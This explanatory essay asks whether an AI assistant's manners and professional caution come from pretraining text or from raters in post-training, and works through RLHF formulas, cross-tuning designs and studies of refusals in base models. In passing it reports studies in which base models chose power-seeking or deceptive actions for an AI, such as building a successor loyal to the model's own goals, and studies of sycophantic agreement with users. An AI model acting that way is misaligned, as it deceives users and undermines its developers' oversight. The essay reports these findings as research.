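# Where an AI assistant's manners and professional caution come from: pretraining text or human raters

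## What are an assistant's social norms, and where in training can they enter?

An AI assistant is a language model, a program that writes by predicting one small piece of text after another, which a developer has trained further to answer people in conversation. Its social norms are the fairly regular ways it treats users, such as thanking them, apologising, softening criticism with praise, turning down some requests, and sending people with worrying symptoms to a doctor. Programmers write very few of these norms as rules. Most come from training, which uses trillions of words, mostly from the web, and a far smaller set of answers and judgements that people or other models produce under a developer's instructions. Researchers disagree about which of these two sources the norms come from.

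Suppose someone writes to an assistant: "This is the poem I'm reading at my sister's wedding on Saturday. Is it any good? Sorry if I'm rambling, my chest has been tight all afternoon." The poem is eight lines of clichéd rhymes. One assistant might reply: "It's weak. 'Love' and 'above' have to go, and nothing in it is about your sister. A tight chest is usually stress." Another might reply: "Congratulations to your sister, and thank you for showing me this. Your first line is lovely, and the middle might be stronger with one real memory of her. But please put the poem aside for now. I'm not a doctor, and a tight chest that lasts for hours can mean heart trouble, so call your emergency number."

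Manners are how an assistant greets, thanks, apologises, hedges, softens criticism and disagrees. They include the congratulations, the thanks, the praise before the fault and the word "might". Professional caution includes the disclaimer about not being a doctor, the push towards an emergency service, and declining a request outright. The blunt reply has manners, though curt ones, but no caution. An assistant could also be rude about the poem and still insist on the phone call. Manners and caution can therefore vary independently and need not have the same origin, which is a reason to treat them separately.

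### From web text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this stage unusually fully for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with its models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. At this stage, norms come from the people who wrote the pages that survived the filters. They wrote for each other, not for a chatbot's users, and their responses to bad poems range from a workshop leader's gentle criticism to a forum troll's abuse. Some of them tell a stranger with chest pain to go to hospital, and others tell him to sleep it off.

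Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. All the training that follows is usually called post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows the difference with two models' completions of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with an executive order, a stray search query and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

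Pretraining and post-training can overlap. Ettinger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 another 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" before calling it a base model. They deliberately included instruction data, so the base model had already trained on the kind of material used to make assistants. Developers can also write norms directly into pretraining data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a model write short first-person reflections that follow a written constitution, and inserted them into about a tenth of the documents used to pretrain models of up to 3 billion parameters.

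Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of questions and good answers, and developers normally count only errors in the answers. Whoever writes the answers therefore supplies the norms through their wording. If the examples open with thanks, the model learns to open with thanks. In 2022, people wrote these answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports about 13,000 prompts for this stage and a team of about 40 contractors.

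Olmo 3's instruction-following version used 2,152,112 prompts, and other models wrote many of the answers. The team replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies in an older dataset with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. About 110,000 of the prompts, or one in twenty, come from datasets the team classifies as safety, the first place to look for professional caution. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a related model trained on almost exactly as many demonstrations, which total 3.4 billion tokens, including prompts.

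Norms can next enter through preference data, records of which of two or more answers a judge preferred. The judge is traditionally a rater, a person the developer pays or invites to write or judge answers. Here the rater sees both replies about the poem and picks one instead of writing her own. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

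Verdicts have to become numbers before a training algorithm can use them at scale, and the tool for this is a reward model, a language model altered so that it puts out a single score for an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula ties the scores to the choices. If reply A has score r_A and reply B has score r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

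If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 95. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Developers fit the model by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the recorded pairs. This loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the rejected one scores well above the chosen one.

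The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons for choosing a reply. If they choose the longer reply about the poem because it gives an emergency number, the reward model may also learn to credit the thanks and the word "lovely" in the same reply.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model to give answers that score well. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the starting model, so the result depends on the starting model as well as on the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and scores an answer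 by how much more likely it has become than it was under the starting model.

For the PPO stage, OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the raters' preferences reached this step only through the reward model. Many developers now add a further round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums, and the program scores whether the answer is right, not its tone. For Tülu 3, that round used about 10,000 prompts, by Lambert's count.

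In AI feedback, a model compares the answers instead of a person, often against written principles. In one version, described in *Open Character Training* (2025), researchers wrote a constitution by hand for each of eleven personas, used it to generate preference pairs for DPO, and then fine-tuned the model on introspective text it had produced itself. The norms here come from both whoever writes the principles and the judging model, whose notion of "warm" comes from its own training. Some preference data involves very little judging. In part of Olmo 3's preference data, which covers 259,922 prompts, a large model wrote the "chosen" answer and a very small model wrote the "rejected" one. GPT models judged another part.

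All of post-training is small compared with the training before it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports about 6.1 trillion tokens up to the end of Olmo 3's base training and 45 billion after it, which is under one per cent as many. For SmolLM3, another open model, the share is about a third of one per cent. The share is somewhat larger when measured in computing power. OpenAI used under 2 per cent as much for InstructGPT's final training runs as for pretraining GPT-3, the model beneath it. Lambert puts the figure at around 5 per cent for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and expects it to keep rising.

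OpenAI's raters judged that a small amount of post-training improved a model's answers more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. A small amount of data can make one of two existing habits the regular one, and it might also install a new habit. The token ratios above don't show which of these happened.

### What "the raters" can mean

The statement that an assistant learned its manners from its raters can be a claim about culture, about paperwork or about an employer.

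Culture means the raters' backgrounds. A rater who grew up among people who praise a poem before faulting it will probably pick the longer reply, while one who finds such praise insincere may pick the curt one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that the contractors' beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal histories may have affected their judgements. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time.

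Norms can enter training through the rater guidelines, which are the developer's written instructions. OpenAI wrote detailed guidelines and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. These instructions seem to have affected InstructGPT, which tended to hedge when a plain answer would do. Asked about a cannonball fired at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome depended on too many factors to say, including the size and density of the ball. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspected that the hedging came partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, which the reward model then picked up. They were in the best position to guess the cause, but they did not test their explanation by changing the instruction. If they are right, raters who would have answered plainly themselves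 could still have helped train the model to hedge by following the guidelines.

The developer also influences which norms raters apply, by deciding whom to hire and what to ask them. OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers on a labelling task, so people whose instincts differed sharply from the researchers' were less likely to be hired. The same paper says that the model is aligned to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and to those of the customers whose prompts made up most of the training questions. The raters' nationalities alone would therefore not reveal whose norms they applied. An experiment that hires raters in two countries and gives both groups the same guidelines measures the effect of culture under those guidelines, but not the effect of changing the guidelines.

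### The competing explanations

One explanation is that pretraining supplies the norms and later training selects among them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view. All three write for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistants. They compare a language model to an author who has learned to voice many characters. In their view, post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, but the model is still voicing a character. Each training example then works as evidence about what sort of character would give such an answer. On that reasoning, a few thousand courteous demonstrations would favour a courteous kind of character, and so would also teach other habits of that character that nobody demonstrated.

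Their evidence includes the distress that Claude models express when users keep asking for harmful content. They know of nothing in post-training that would directly reward this. In *The persona selection model*, a shorter companion piece, Anthropic says that it does train Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, but that human-likeness in general is the default.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that directions in a model's internal activity corresponding to character traits appear early in pretraining, and that directions taken from a base model still steer the finished assistants built on it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters can take on their traits when it acts as the assistant. Both experiments show that an assistant uses material from pretraining, but not that its particular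 way of handling a bad poem was there beforehand. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and Anthropic adds that longer and heavier post-training may make future assistants less like characters.

The rival view is that raters and their instructions create the norms. The web contains both replies to the poem, and something had to make the assistant give one of them regularly. A base model has no settled way of treating a person in pain, and an assistant acquires one when someone writes a guideline and someone else applies it. A defender of selection can answer that raters only choose among norms already in the text, which may reduce the dispute to one about words. But the two views do make different predictions. If pretraining supplies the norms, two base models given identical post-training data should keep some of their differences. If raters create them, the two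 models should end up much alike, and new guidelines should change an assistant's conduct whatever base model it is built on.

Lambert's view is somewhere in between. He calls post-training "elicitation", meaning that it draws out what a base model already holds, but he thinks this description is likely to be correct only when the post-training is light. He also rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, an earlier claim that models learn almost everything in pretraining and that alignment teaches them little more than which format to use with users.

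The remaining explanation is that assistants copy their norms from earlier assistants. It requires only demonstrations, which now often come from other models, and assumes nothing about character or raters' preferences. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that models fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, gave markedly neutral answers on contested topics. They think the likely reason is that GPT-3.5, which tended towards neutral and refusal-style answers, wrote the replies. Olmo 3's demonstrations would pass on GPT-4.1's habits in the same way. Copying could well explain why assistants from unrelated companies sound so similar, but it doesn't explain where earlier models such as GPT-4.1 got their manners.

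## How can the effect of pretraining be separated from the effect of raters?

Pretraining and post-training both shape every reply a finished assistant gives, so researchers cannot separate their effects by reading the replies. They have to change one and hold the other fixed. The result they should expect depends on how the two combine, which follows a fairly simple formula when the assistant is trained against a reward model.

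### How the base model and the reward combine

Write x for the user's message, y for a possible reply and r(x, y) for the reward model's score for that reply. Reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI used for InstructGPT looks for the model π with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{base})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the penalty for drifting, in which the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from the base model's. The constant β sets how much drift a point of reward can buy. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the solution:

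$$\text{final}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\text{base}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Z_x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for base(y | x) and substituting the result into the first expression shows why no other model does better. The rewards cancel, leaving (log Z_x − KL(π ‖ final))/β. Z_x doesn't depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, so the expression is largest when π equals the final model.

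*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior expectation about replies and the reward as the evidence that updates it. Training therefore rescales probabilities that the base model already had.

Suppose there are only two possible replies to a question, a hedged one and a plain one. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other removes Z_x:

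$$\frac{\text{final(hedged)}}{\text{final(plain)}} = \frac{\text{base(hedged)}}{\text{base(plain)}} \times e^{\beta\,(r_{\text{hedged}} - r_{\text{plain}})}$$

If raters like hedging enough that the exponent is 2, training multiplies the odds of a hedged reply by e², or about 7.4. A base model that hedges 20 per cent of the time has odds of 1 to 4. Training raises them to 7.4 to 4, so the finished assistant hedges about 65 per cent of the time. With the same raters, a base model that hedges 1 per cent of the time starts with odds of 1 to 99 and ends with odds of 7.4 to 99, which is about 7 per cent. To bring this second model up to 65 per cent, the raters would have to multiply its odds by about 180.

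Neither assistant reproduces the raters' preference. With β at 1, a two-point lead in reward means that raters chose the hedged reply 88 per cent of the time, and an assistant would match that figure only if its base model had given the two replies equal probability. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this distortion occurs even with a perfect reward model. It can also be large. When they sampled pairs of replies from a Llama 2 model, the model's relative probabilities for the two were very often close to 0 or 1, while the probabilities implied by the reward model were much more even. They aren't sure why, but suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because the probability of a long reply is a product of many probabilities.

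The formula partly supports both sides of the dispute about origins. A reply with zero probability in the base model stays at zero whatever the raters think of it, as expected if raters merely select among replies the model could already produce. But language models give almost every sentence some tiny probability, so enough pressure from raters can make a very rare reply common.

Real training departs from the formula in ways that make its two terms harder to separate. The "base" is usually the model after it has trained on demonstrations, as Xiao and colleagues note, so a starting rate of 20 per cent may already reflect the influence of whoever wrote the example answers. The reward also reflects more than the raters' judgments, because reward models keep some leanings from the language models they were built on, as Christian and colleagues found. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through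 a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that PPO and similar methods only approximate the objective. The formula is best used as a guide to what a comparison should show.

### Five comparisons

The easiest comparison is between a base model and the assistant its developer made from it. If the base model already tells people with chest tightness to see a doctor, raters weren't needed to introduce that habit. Any difference between the two models, however, reflects the combined effect of everything in post-training, including demonstrations, raters, their guidelines and any AI feedback. The comparison also can't show how the assistant would have behaved if it had been trained with different raters.

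Researchers also can't give the base and tuned models exactly the same prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies how models come to agree with a wrong answer that the user has endorsed. The base model has no chat format, so it was given plain text to complete. Even the phrase "I believe the answer is" was a problem, because it relies on a convention, learned in post-training, that "I" is the user and "you" is the model. With the prompts adjusted, the mechanism appeared in the base model too, though post-training had strengthened it. The ten components that contributed most to carrying the user's opinion had an average effect of 0.116 in the tuned model and 0.051 in the base model. The components that retrieve the answer had hardly changed.

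Training different base models on the same preference data tests the prediction that raters' norms will make them alike, but the result depends on how likeness is measured. Under the formula, a common reward multiplies both models' odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. If the raters' exponent were 8 instead of 2, the models that began at 20 and 1 per cent would finish at 99.9 and 97 per cent, which are close as percentages even though the ratio of the odds hasn't changed. A gap that remains shows that the starting model matters under that particular pressure, but not how much a change of raters would have mattered.

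The training that the starting models have already had also matters. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied how models describe a bad cake or poem to the person who made it. It compared eight combinations of two models, two preference datasets and two training methods. Both models, from the Qwen and Llama families, were instruction-tuned versions, so their developers had already given them a round of post-training. The influence of the starting model in such an experiment therefore includes the developer's earlier raters or demonstrations as well as its web text.

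Researchers can also train copies of one base model on judgements from different pools of raters. Everything except the judgements stays the same, so a difference in conduct larger than chance must come from the judgements. This comparison can't detect the effect of preferences that the pools share. If both pools like a reply to open with thanks, both assistants will open with thanks, and the experiment will show no effect of raters on thanking. Each model must also be trained only on its own pool's judgements. In half of Murthy and colleagues' runs, the same ready-made reward model scored the answers for both datasets, and its makers had trained it on parts of both, so the scores in those runs didn't reflect either dataset alone.

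Cross-tuning combines these two comparisons by training each of two base models separately on each of two post-training datasets. With the resulting four assistants, a researcher can compare the effect of changing the base model with the effect of changing the data, and check whether one depends on the other. Like those comparisons, cross-tuning cannot detect the influence of norms that the base models or the datasets have in common.

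The effect of pretraining text can be isolated by pretraining models that differ only in their text and then treating them identically. Comparing two companies' base models doesn't isolate it, because they also differ in size, design, languages and filtering. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, one on text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on ordinary text plus about one per cent of invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

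The team then asked each base model to choose between a good and a bad course of action for an AI, such as whether to build a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose training text included descriptions of well-behaved AI. All four models then received the same post-training, using the same demonstrations and preference data. When instructed afterwards to be helpful, honest and harmless, the same two models chose the bad option 34 and 9 per cent of the time, so a difference due to the pretraining text remained after identical post-training.

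The model that had read about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before post-training, at 51 per cent, yet afterwards it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. The formula gives no reason to expect this if a common reward simply rescales the odds. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad conduct early in training may make such conduct easier for later training to find and remove. Their questions concern power and deception, not manners. The invented documents also matched many of the test questions closely, although the gains carried over to questions for which the team had written no documents. The experiment shows that one per cent of the text can matter a good deal when it is aimed at the behaviour being tested. It doesn't show whether the ordinary mixture of web pages has a comparable effect on a model's manners.

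Such experiments take a lot of computing time. Each of the four runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, although the team got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training. A few developers have gone further and changed nearly all the text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, along with a "modern twin" of the same design trained on web pages. In its model list, talkie-lm offers the twin for controlled comparisons. But the two models differ in more than their manners. The vintage model is also less capable, because scanning errors in old books slow learning, and its training text includes some later history that the filters missed.

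Talkie's post-training shows that a judge can introduce new habits. Its makers avoided modern chat transcripts and took their first demonstrations from sources such as etiquette and letter-writing manuals. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and after that stage a smaller version of the model answered in the numbered-list style of web articles. This is one anecdote about style, but it is fairly clean evidence, because a model trained on pre-1931 prose had few such articles to imitate.

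### Why there is no single share

Suppose a laboratory trains base models A and B with raters from pools X and Y. It describes a tight chest to each finished assistant many times and counts the replies that advise seeing a doctor. It then repeats the experiment with a third pool, Z, whose raters have similar preferences to those in X.

| Percentage of replies advising a doctor | Raters X | Raters Y | Raters Z |
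|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 60 | 40 | 58 |
| Base B | 50 | 20 | 47 |

With raters X and Y, the four assistants average 42.5. Base A's two assistants average 50 and base B's average 35, so each base is 7.5 points from the overall average. The averages for X and Y are 55 and 30, each 12.5 points from it. Adding the two effects to the overall average gives a figure that is 2.5 points off for every assistant. This remainder is the interaction, the extent to which the raters' effect depends on the base. Variance is calculated from the squares of these differences, which are 56.25 for the base, 156.25 for the raters and 6.25 for the interaction, a total of 218.75. The base therefore accounts for about 26 per cent of the variance, the raters for 71 per cent and the interaction for 3 per cent. A newspaper could fairly report from these figures that an assistant's medical caution comes mostly from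 its raters.

If raters Z replace raters Y, while the base models and raters X stay the same, the same calculation attributes about 94 per cent to the base model and about 5 per cent to the raters. The newspaper would then have to report the opposite conclusion. Yet the average gap between the two base models has shrunk, from 15 points to 10.5. Its share rose only because X and Z are so alike that little else varies. The raters' share can be inflated in the same way. If B were a near-copy of A, with 59 per cent under X and 38 under Y, the raters' share would exceed 99 per cent.

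The share of an assistant's manners and caution that comes from raters depends on which other raters and base models are in the comparison. Researchers choose these alternatives, and the choice affects the result even when they have good reasons for it. For the published cross-tuning experiment, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) deliberately picked two models whose biases had moved in opposite directions under their original tuning. That choice makes an effect easier to detect, but it also partly determines how large each share can be. Reporting the difference in percentage points between named alternatives is more honest than reporting a share, because the difference doesn't change when someone adds a third pool of raters.

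It makes sense to analyse the logarithms of the odds as well as the percentages, because identical pressure from raters can move two base models by very different numbers of percentage points. In the hedging example, the two models rose by 45 points and by 6, so an analysis in points would report a strong interaction where there was none. The X and Y table does show an interaction in the odds. Replacing X with Y cuts base A's odds of advising a doctor by a factor of 2.25, from 1.5 to 0.67. The same cut would take base B from 50 per cent to about 31, but the actual figure is 20, so Y's raters moved B further than they moved A. Using log odds changes the results for this table little, giving 27 per cent for the base model, 68 for the raters and 5 for the interaction.

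Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples, can produce models that behave differently. The two-point difference between X and Z under base A might therefore be due to chance. Itzhak and colleagues trained each combination three times to measure this variation.

When every base model and every rater pool shares a norm, there is no variance to divide between them. If all the assistants in the table thanked the user every time, for example, the calculation would attribute thanking to neither pretraining nor raters, although the habit obviously has a source. Cross-tuning is therefore least able to trace the habits that make assistants sound alike. To trace those, a researcher needs a comparison that lacks the habit, such as an untuned base model or a model pretrained on different text.

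### What stands in the way

Most of these comparisons can't be made for the most widely used assistants, because they require a base model and records of what raters chose, and few developers release either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much developers disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. Even Olmo 3, whose data is public, provides little evidence about human raters, because other models wrote and judged so many of the responses used to train it.

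Many available base models were trained on chatbot conversations from the web, so they may already have picked up manners that another company's raters rewarded. A habit that appears before post-training could therefore still have come from raters.

The third difficulty is that switching preference datasets usually changes the raters, their instructions, the questions and the answers together. Murthy and colleagues compared a dataset of human judgements that emphasises harmlessness with a dataset of a model's judgements that emphasises following instructions and telling the truth. If an assistant became kinder under the first, the cause could be the human raters, the emphasis on harmlessness or both. Separating these causes would take another crossed experiment, in which two groups of raters from different backgrounds judged the same answers, with half of each group using one set of guidelines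 and half using another. Researchers would then have to train an assistant several times on each of the four sets of judgements to learn whether any difference among the raters had affected the model.

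## How does a model behave before any rater has judged it?

A base model that receives the message about the wedding poem may not reply to it. Pretraining has taught it to continue documents, and a forum post can continue with another post, a string of jokes or the same question again. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) list the usual failures in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*: untuned models repeat the question, make up new ones, or add background without answering. To learn how a base model would treat the sender, a researcher must first get it to reply, and her method affects the manners of the reply.

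### The frame around the question

Researchers usually get a reply from a pretrained model by writing the start of a conversation. They put the message after a label such as "User:", type "Assistant:" on the next line and let the model continue. The model writes a reply because that is the most likely text to come next. Marks and colleagues describe a fuller version from 2021 that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the question. Neither version involves training, so the model's parameters stay as pretraining left them.

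The frame brings manners with it, however, because some kinds of people are more likely than others to write under the label "Assistant". A model's reply can be described as a blend of what different kinds of writer would say, weighted by how well each fits the document so far. If c is a kind of writer, then

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{reply} \mid c, \text{prompt})$$

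This can describe the model's predictions even if the model stores no list of writers. Suppose that only two kinds of writer might answer the man with the tight chest. Careful professionals send him to a doctor 90 per cent of the time, and forum regulars do so 30 per cent of the time. If the bare message implies a 10 per cent chance that a professional is answering, the advice appears in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36 per cent of replies. Adding the label "Assistant" to the prompt changes that chance without further training. If the label is nine times as common above a professional's writing as above a forum regular's, the odds of a professional rise from 1:9 to 1:1, and the advice appears 60 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence that describes the assistant as polite, with the same ninefold effect, raises the odds to 9:1 and the advice to 84 per cent.

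*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) measured how often base models decline harmful requests. The discussion under the post includes a further check on Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public text collection called the Pile. With the bare labels "User" and "Assistant", Pythia refused 13 per cent of harmful requests. With an opening sentence about a curious user and an AI assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, though the sentence doesn't mention refusing. Many of these refusals were claims that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help, so the 100 per cent overstates how often it declined because a request was harmful, but the wording of the opening clearly had a large effect.

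Lin and colleagues made a more gradual comparison by prompting the base version of Llama 2 7B in several ways and having OpenAI's models score the replies from 1 to 5. ChatGPT scored the safety of replies to 200 hostile or malicious requests, and GPT-4 scored the other qualities of replies to 800 ordinary ones.

| Llama 2 7B | Safety | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, question in a plain template | 1.57 | 3.09 |
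| Base model, after plainly written example answers | 1.97 | 3.23 |
| Base model, after three restyled examples and an instruction | 4.29 | 4.65 |
| Base model, after eight restyled examples and an instruction | 4.97 | 4.61 |
| Chat version, after post-training | 5.00 | 4.70 |

The three restyled examples and the instruction total 671 words. With them, the base model gained most of the safety score and nearly all of the engagement score that Meta's post-training produced. The plain examples barely helped, so the style of the examples mattered more than their presence.

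Lin and colleagues observed that people preferred the polite, well-structured answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and wrote their examples to match. They took the instruction, which asks for politeness and honesty and allows refusals, from the one Meta supplied for Llama 2's chat version. One of the three examples responds to a question about how to torture a friend who stole money by comforting the user, suggesting something constructive and adding a disclaimer. So the base model was imitating norms that other companies' raters had already rewarded. It imitated them well after seeing three examples, which shows that pretraining had made the norms easy to elicit. The score of 1.57 is better evidence of how the model behaves when nothing prompts it to follow them.

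### Refusals without raters

Refusal is the easiest of an assistant's social norms to count, and many researchers had assumed that it came entirely from post-training. Web pages seem an unlikely place to learn it, since few contain a harmful request followed by a polite refusal. Kissane and colleagues tested the assumption on three model families, using Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's LLaMA 1 (7 billion). They gave each base model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, had it write its most likely continuation of each, and counted replies that began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". They then did the same with a chat version of each model.

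The base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful requests on average, and the chat versions 90 per cent. Both groups refused about 3 per cent of harmless requests. If the averages are taken at face value, post-training multiplied the odds of refusing a harmful request by about ten. The opening sentence about politeness shifted Pythia more than post-training shifted these three models. Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact base rates, since a small edit to the prompt can change them considerably. They had removed the politeness sentence from LLaMA 1's prompt to keep it from inflating the count.

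Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in chat models, a pattern of internal activity that differs between harmful and harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues calculated it by averaging a model's activity over 32 requests of each kind and subtracting one average from the other. When they added the direction to a base model's activity, the model refused over 88 per cent of harmful requests and also began refusing harmless ones. When they removed it from the Qwen and Gemma base models, nearly all refusals disappeared. A direction taken from the chat version also worked in its base model. In these two families, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base models already used.

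Readers of the post objected that these might not be base models in the usual sense. According to its report on Qwen 2, the next generation, Alibaba used its own models to write pretraining text and mixed in high-quality instruction data. Nobody outside Alibaba knows whether Qwen 1.5 had the same treatment. But in the experiment, the Qwen base model handled the company's chat format, including its special markers, without trouble, which is hard to explain if it had learned only from ordinary web pages. For Gemma 2, Google filtered the pretraining text to make unsafe output less likely. Lawrence Chan, who raised both points, guessed that filtering could encourage refusals. Deleting documents in which someone answers a dangerous question raises the proportion of refusals in those that remain.

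A model can also pick up an assistant's manners more simply, from the chatbot conversations that have spread over the web since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Marks and colleagues write that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters that current assistants play, and that the idea of "an AI assistant" may become clearer as each generation builds on the last.

LLaMA 1 is the test case because Meta collected all of its web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The other sources, such as books and code, made up less than a tenth of the mixture and are unlikely to contain ChatGPT's refusals. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. Confusion probably doesn't explain this, although the model sometimes just repeated the instruction, because a confused model should refuse harmless requests as well. If the 3 per cent refusal rate for harmless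 requests is an average over the same three models, LLaMA 1 refused at most about a tenth of them, even if the other two refused none. Kissane and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Qi and colleagues that found refusals in the base version of Llama 2, whose text ends in September 2022.

So chatbot text doesn't explain away these refusals, but they are a different sort of refusal. LLaMA 1 tended to give short, blunt statements, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Steering LLaMA 1 with its own refusal direction often produced claims that it didn't understand or wasn't capable. Removing that direction didn't stop the refusals, so they probably don't depend on a single mechanism as Qwen's and Gemma's do. One commenter's best guess was that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common online, which would fit LLaMA 1's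 output.

Web text from before 2022 seems to have been enough to teach a model to decline requests, mostly by saying it can't help. Apologies, explanations of why the request is wrong and offers of something safer appear only in chat versions or in base models whose training text may include chat model output. But LLaMA 1 is also weaker than the other two models, and, as Kissane and colleagues note, its bluntness might come from that rather than from the date of its text. With only one model trained only on the older text, nobody can tell the two explanations apart.

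A base model can label behaviour as polite or rude much as people would and still write abrupt replies. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), had base models label everyday moral claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, by searching for the set of labels that fitted together best. Without any human labels, the models' answers matched people's judgements at least 81 per cent of the time.

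### Comparing the two models word by word

Counting refusals shows how often a habit appears, while comparing models token by token can show where in a reply the tuned model departs from its base. In the best-known comparison of this kind, from 2023, Lin and colleagues had a tuned model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most likely next token. At every position in each answer, they checked how highly the base model ranked the chosen token, given the question and the answer up to that point. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked the token first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

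At 77.7 per cent of positions, the token chosen by Llama 2 7B's chat version was also the base model's first choice (an "unshifted" position). It was in the base model's top three at 92.2 per cent, and the remaining 7.8 per cent were shifted. Two other pairs, Llama 2 with Vicuna and Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version, gave similar results, with between 5 and 8 per cent of positions shifted. Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dog breeds, were mostly at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens mostly expressed politeness or caution: "Thank", "Hello", "Great" (as in "Great question"), "glad", "sorry", "However", "cannot", and the beginnings of "apologise" and of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder.

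Shifts were also concentrated at the start of replies. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice of token was on average among the base model's top five, and the gap between the models kept narrowing as the reply got longer. Lin and colleagues point out that a base model will fluently complete the answer if given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

They took this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, and people have often cited the result as evidence that post-training does very little. That may be fair for facts, but for manners the result suggests nearly the opposite, because the few words that post-training changed are the ones that make up manners.

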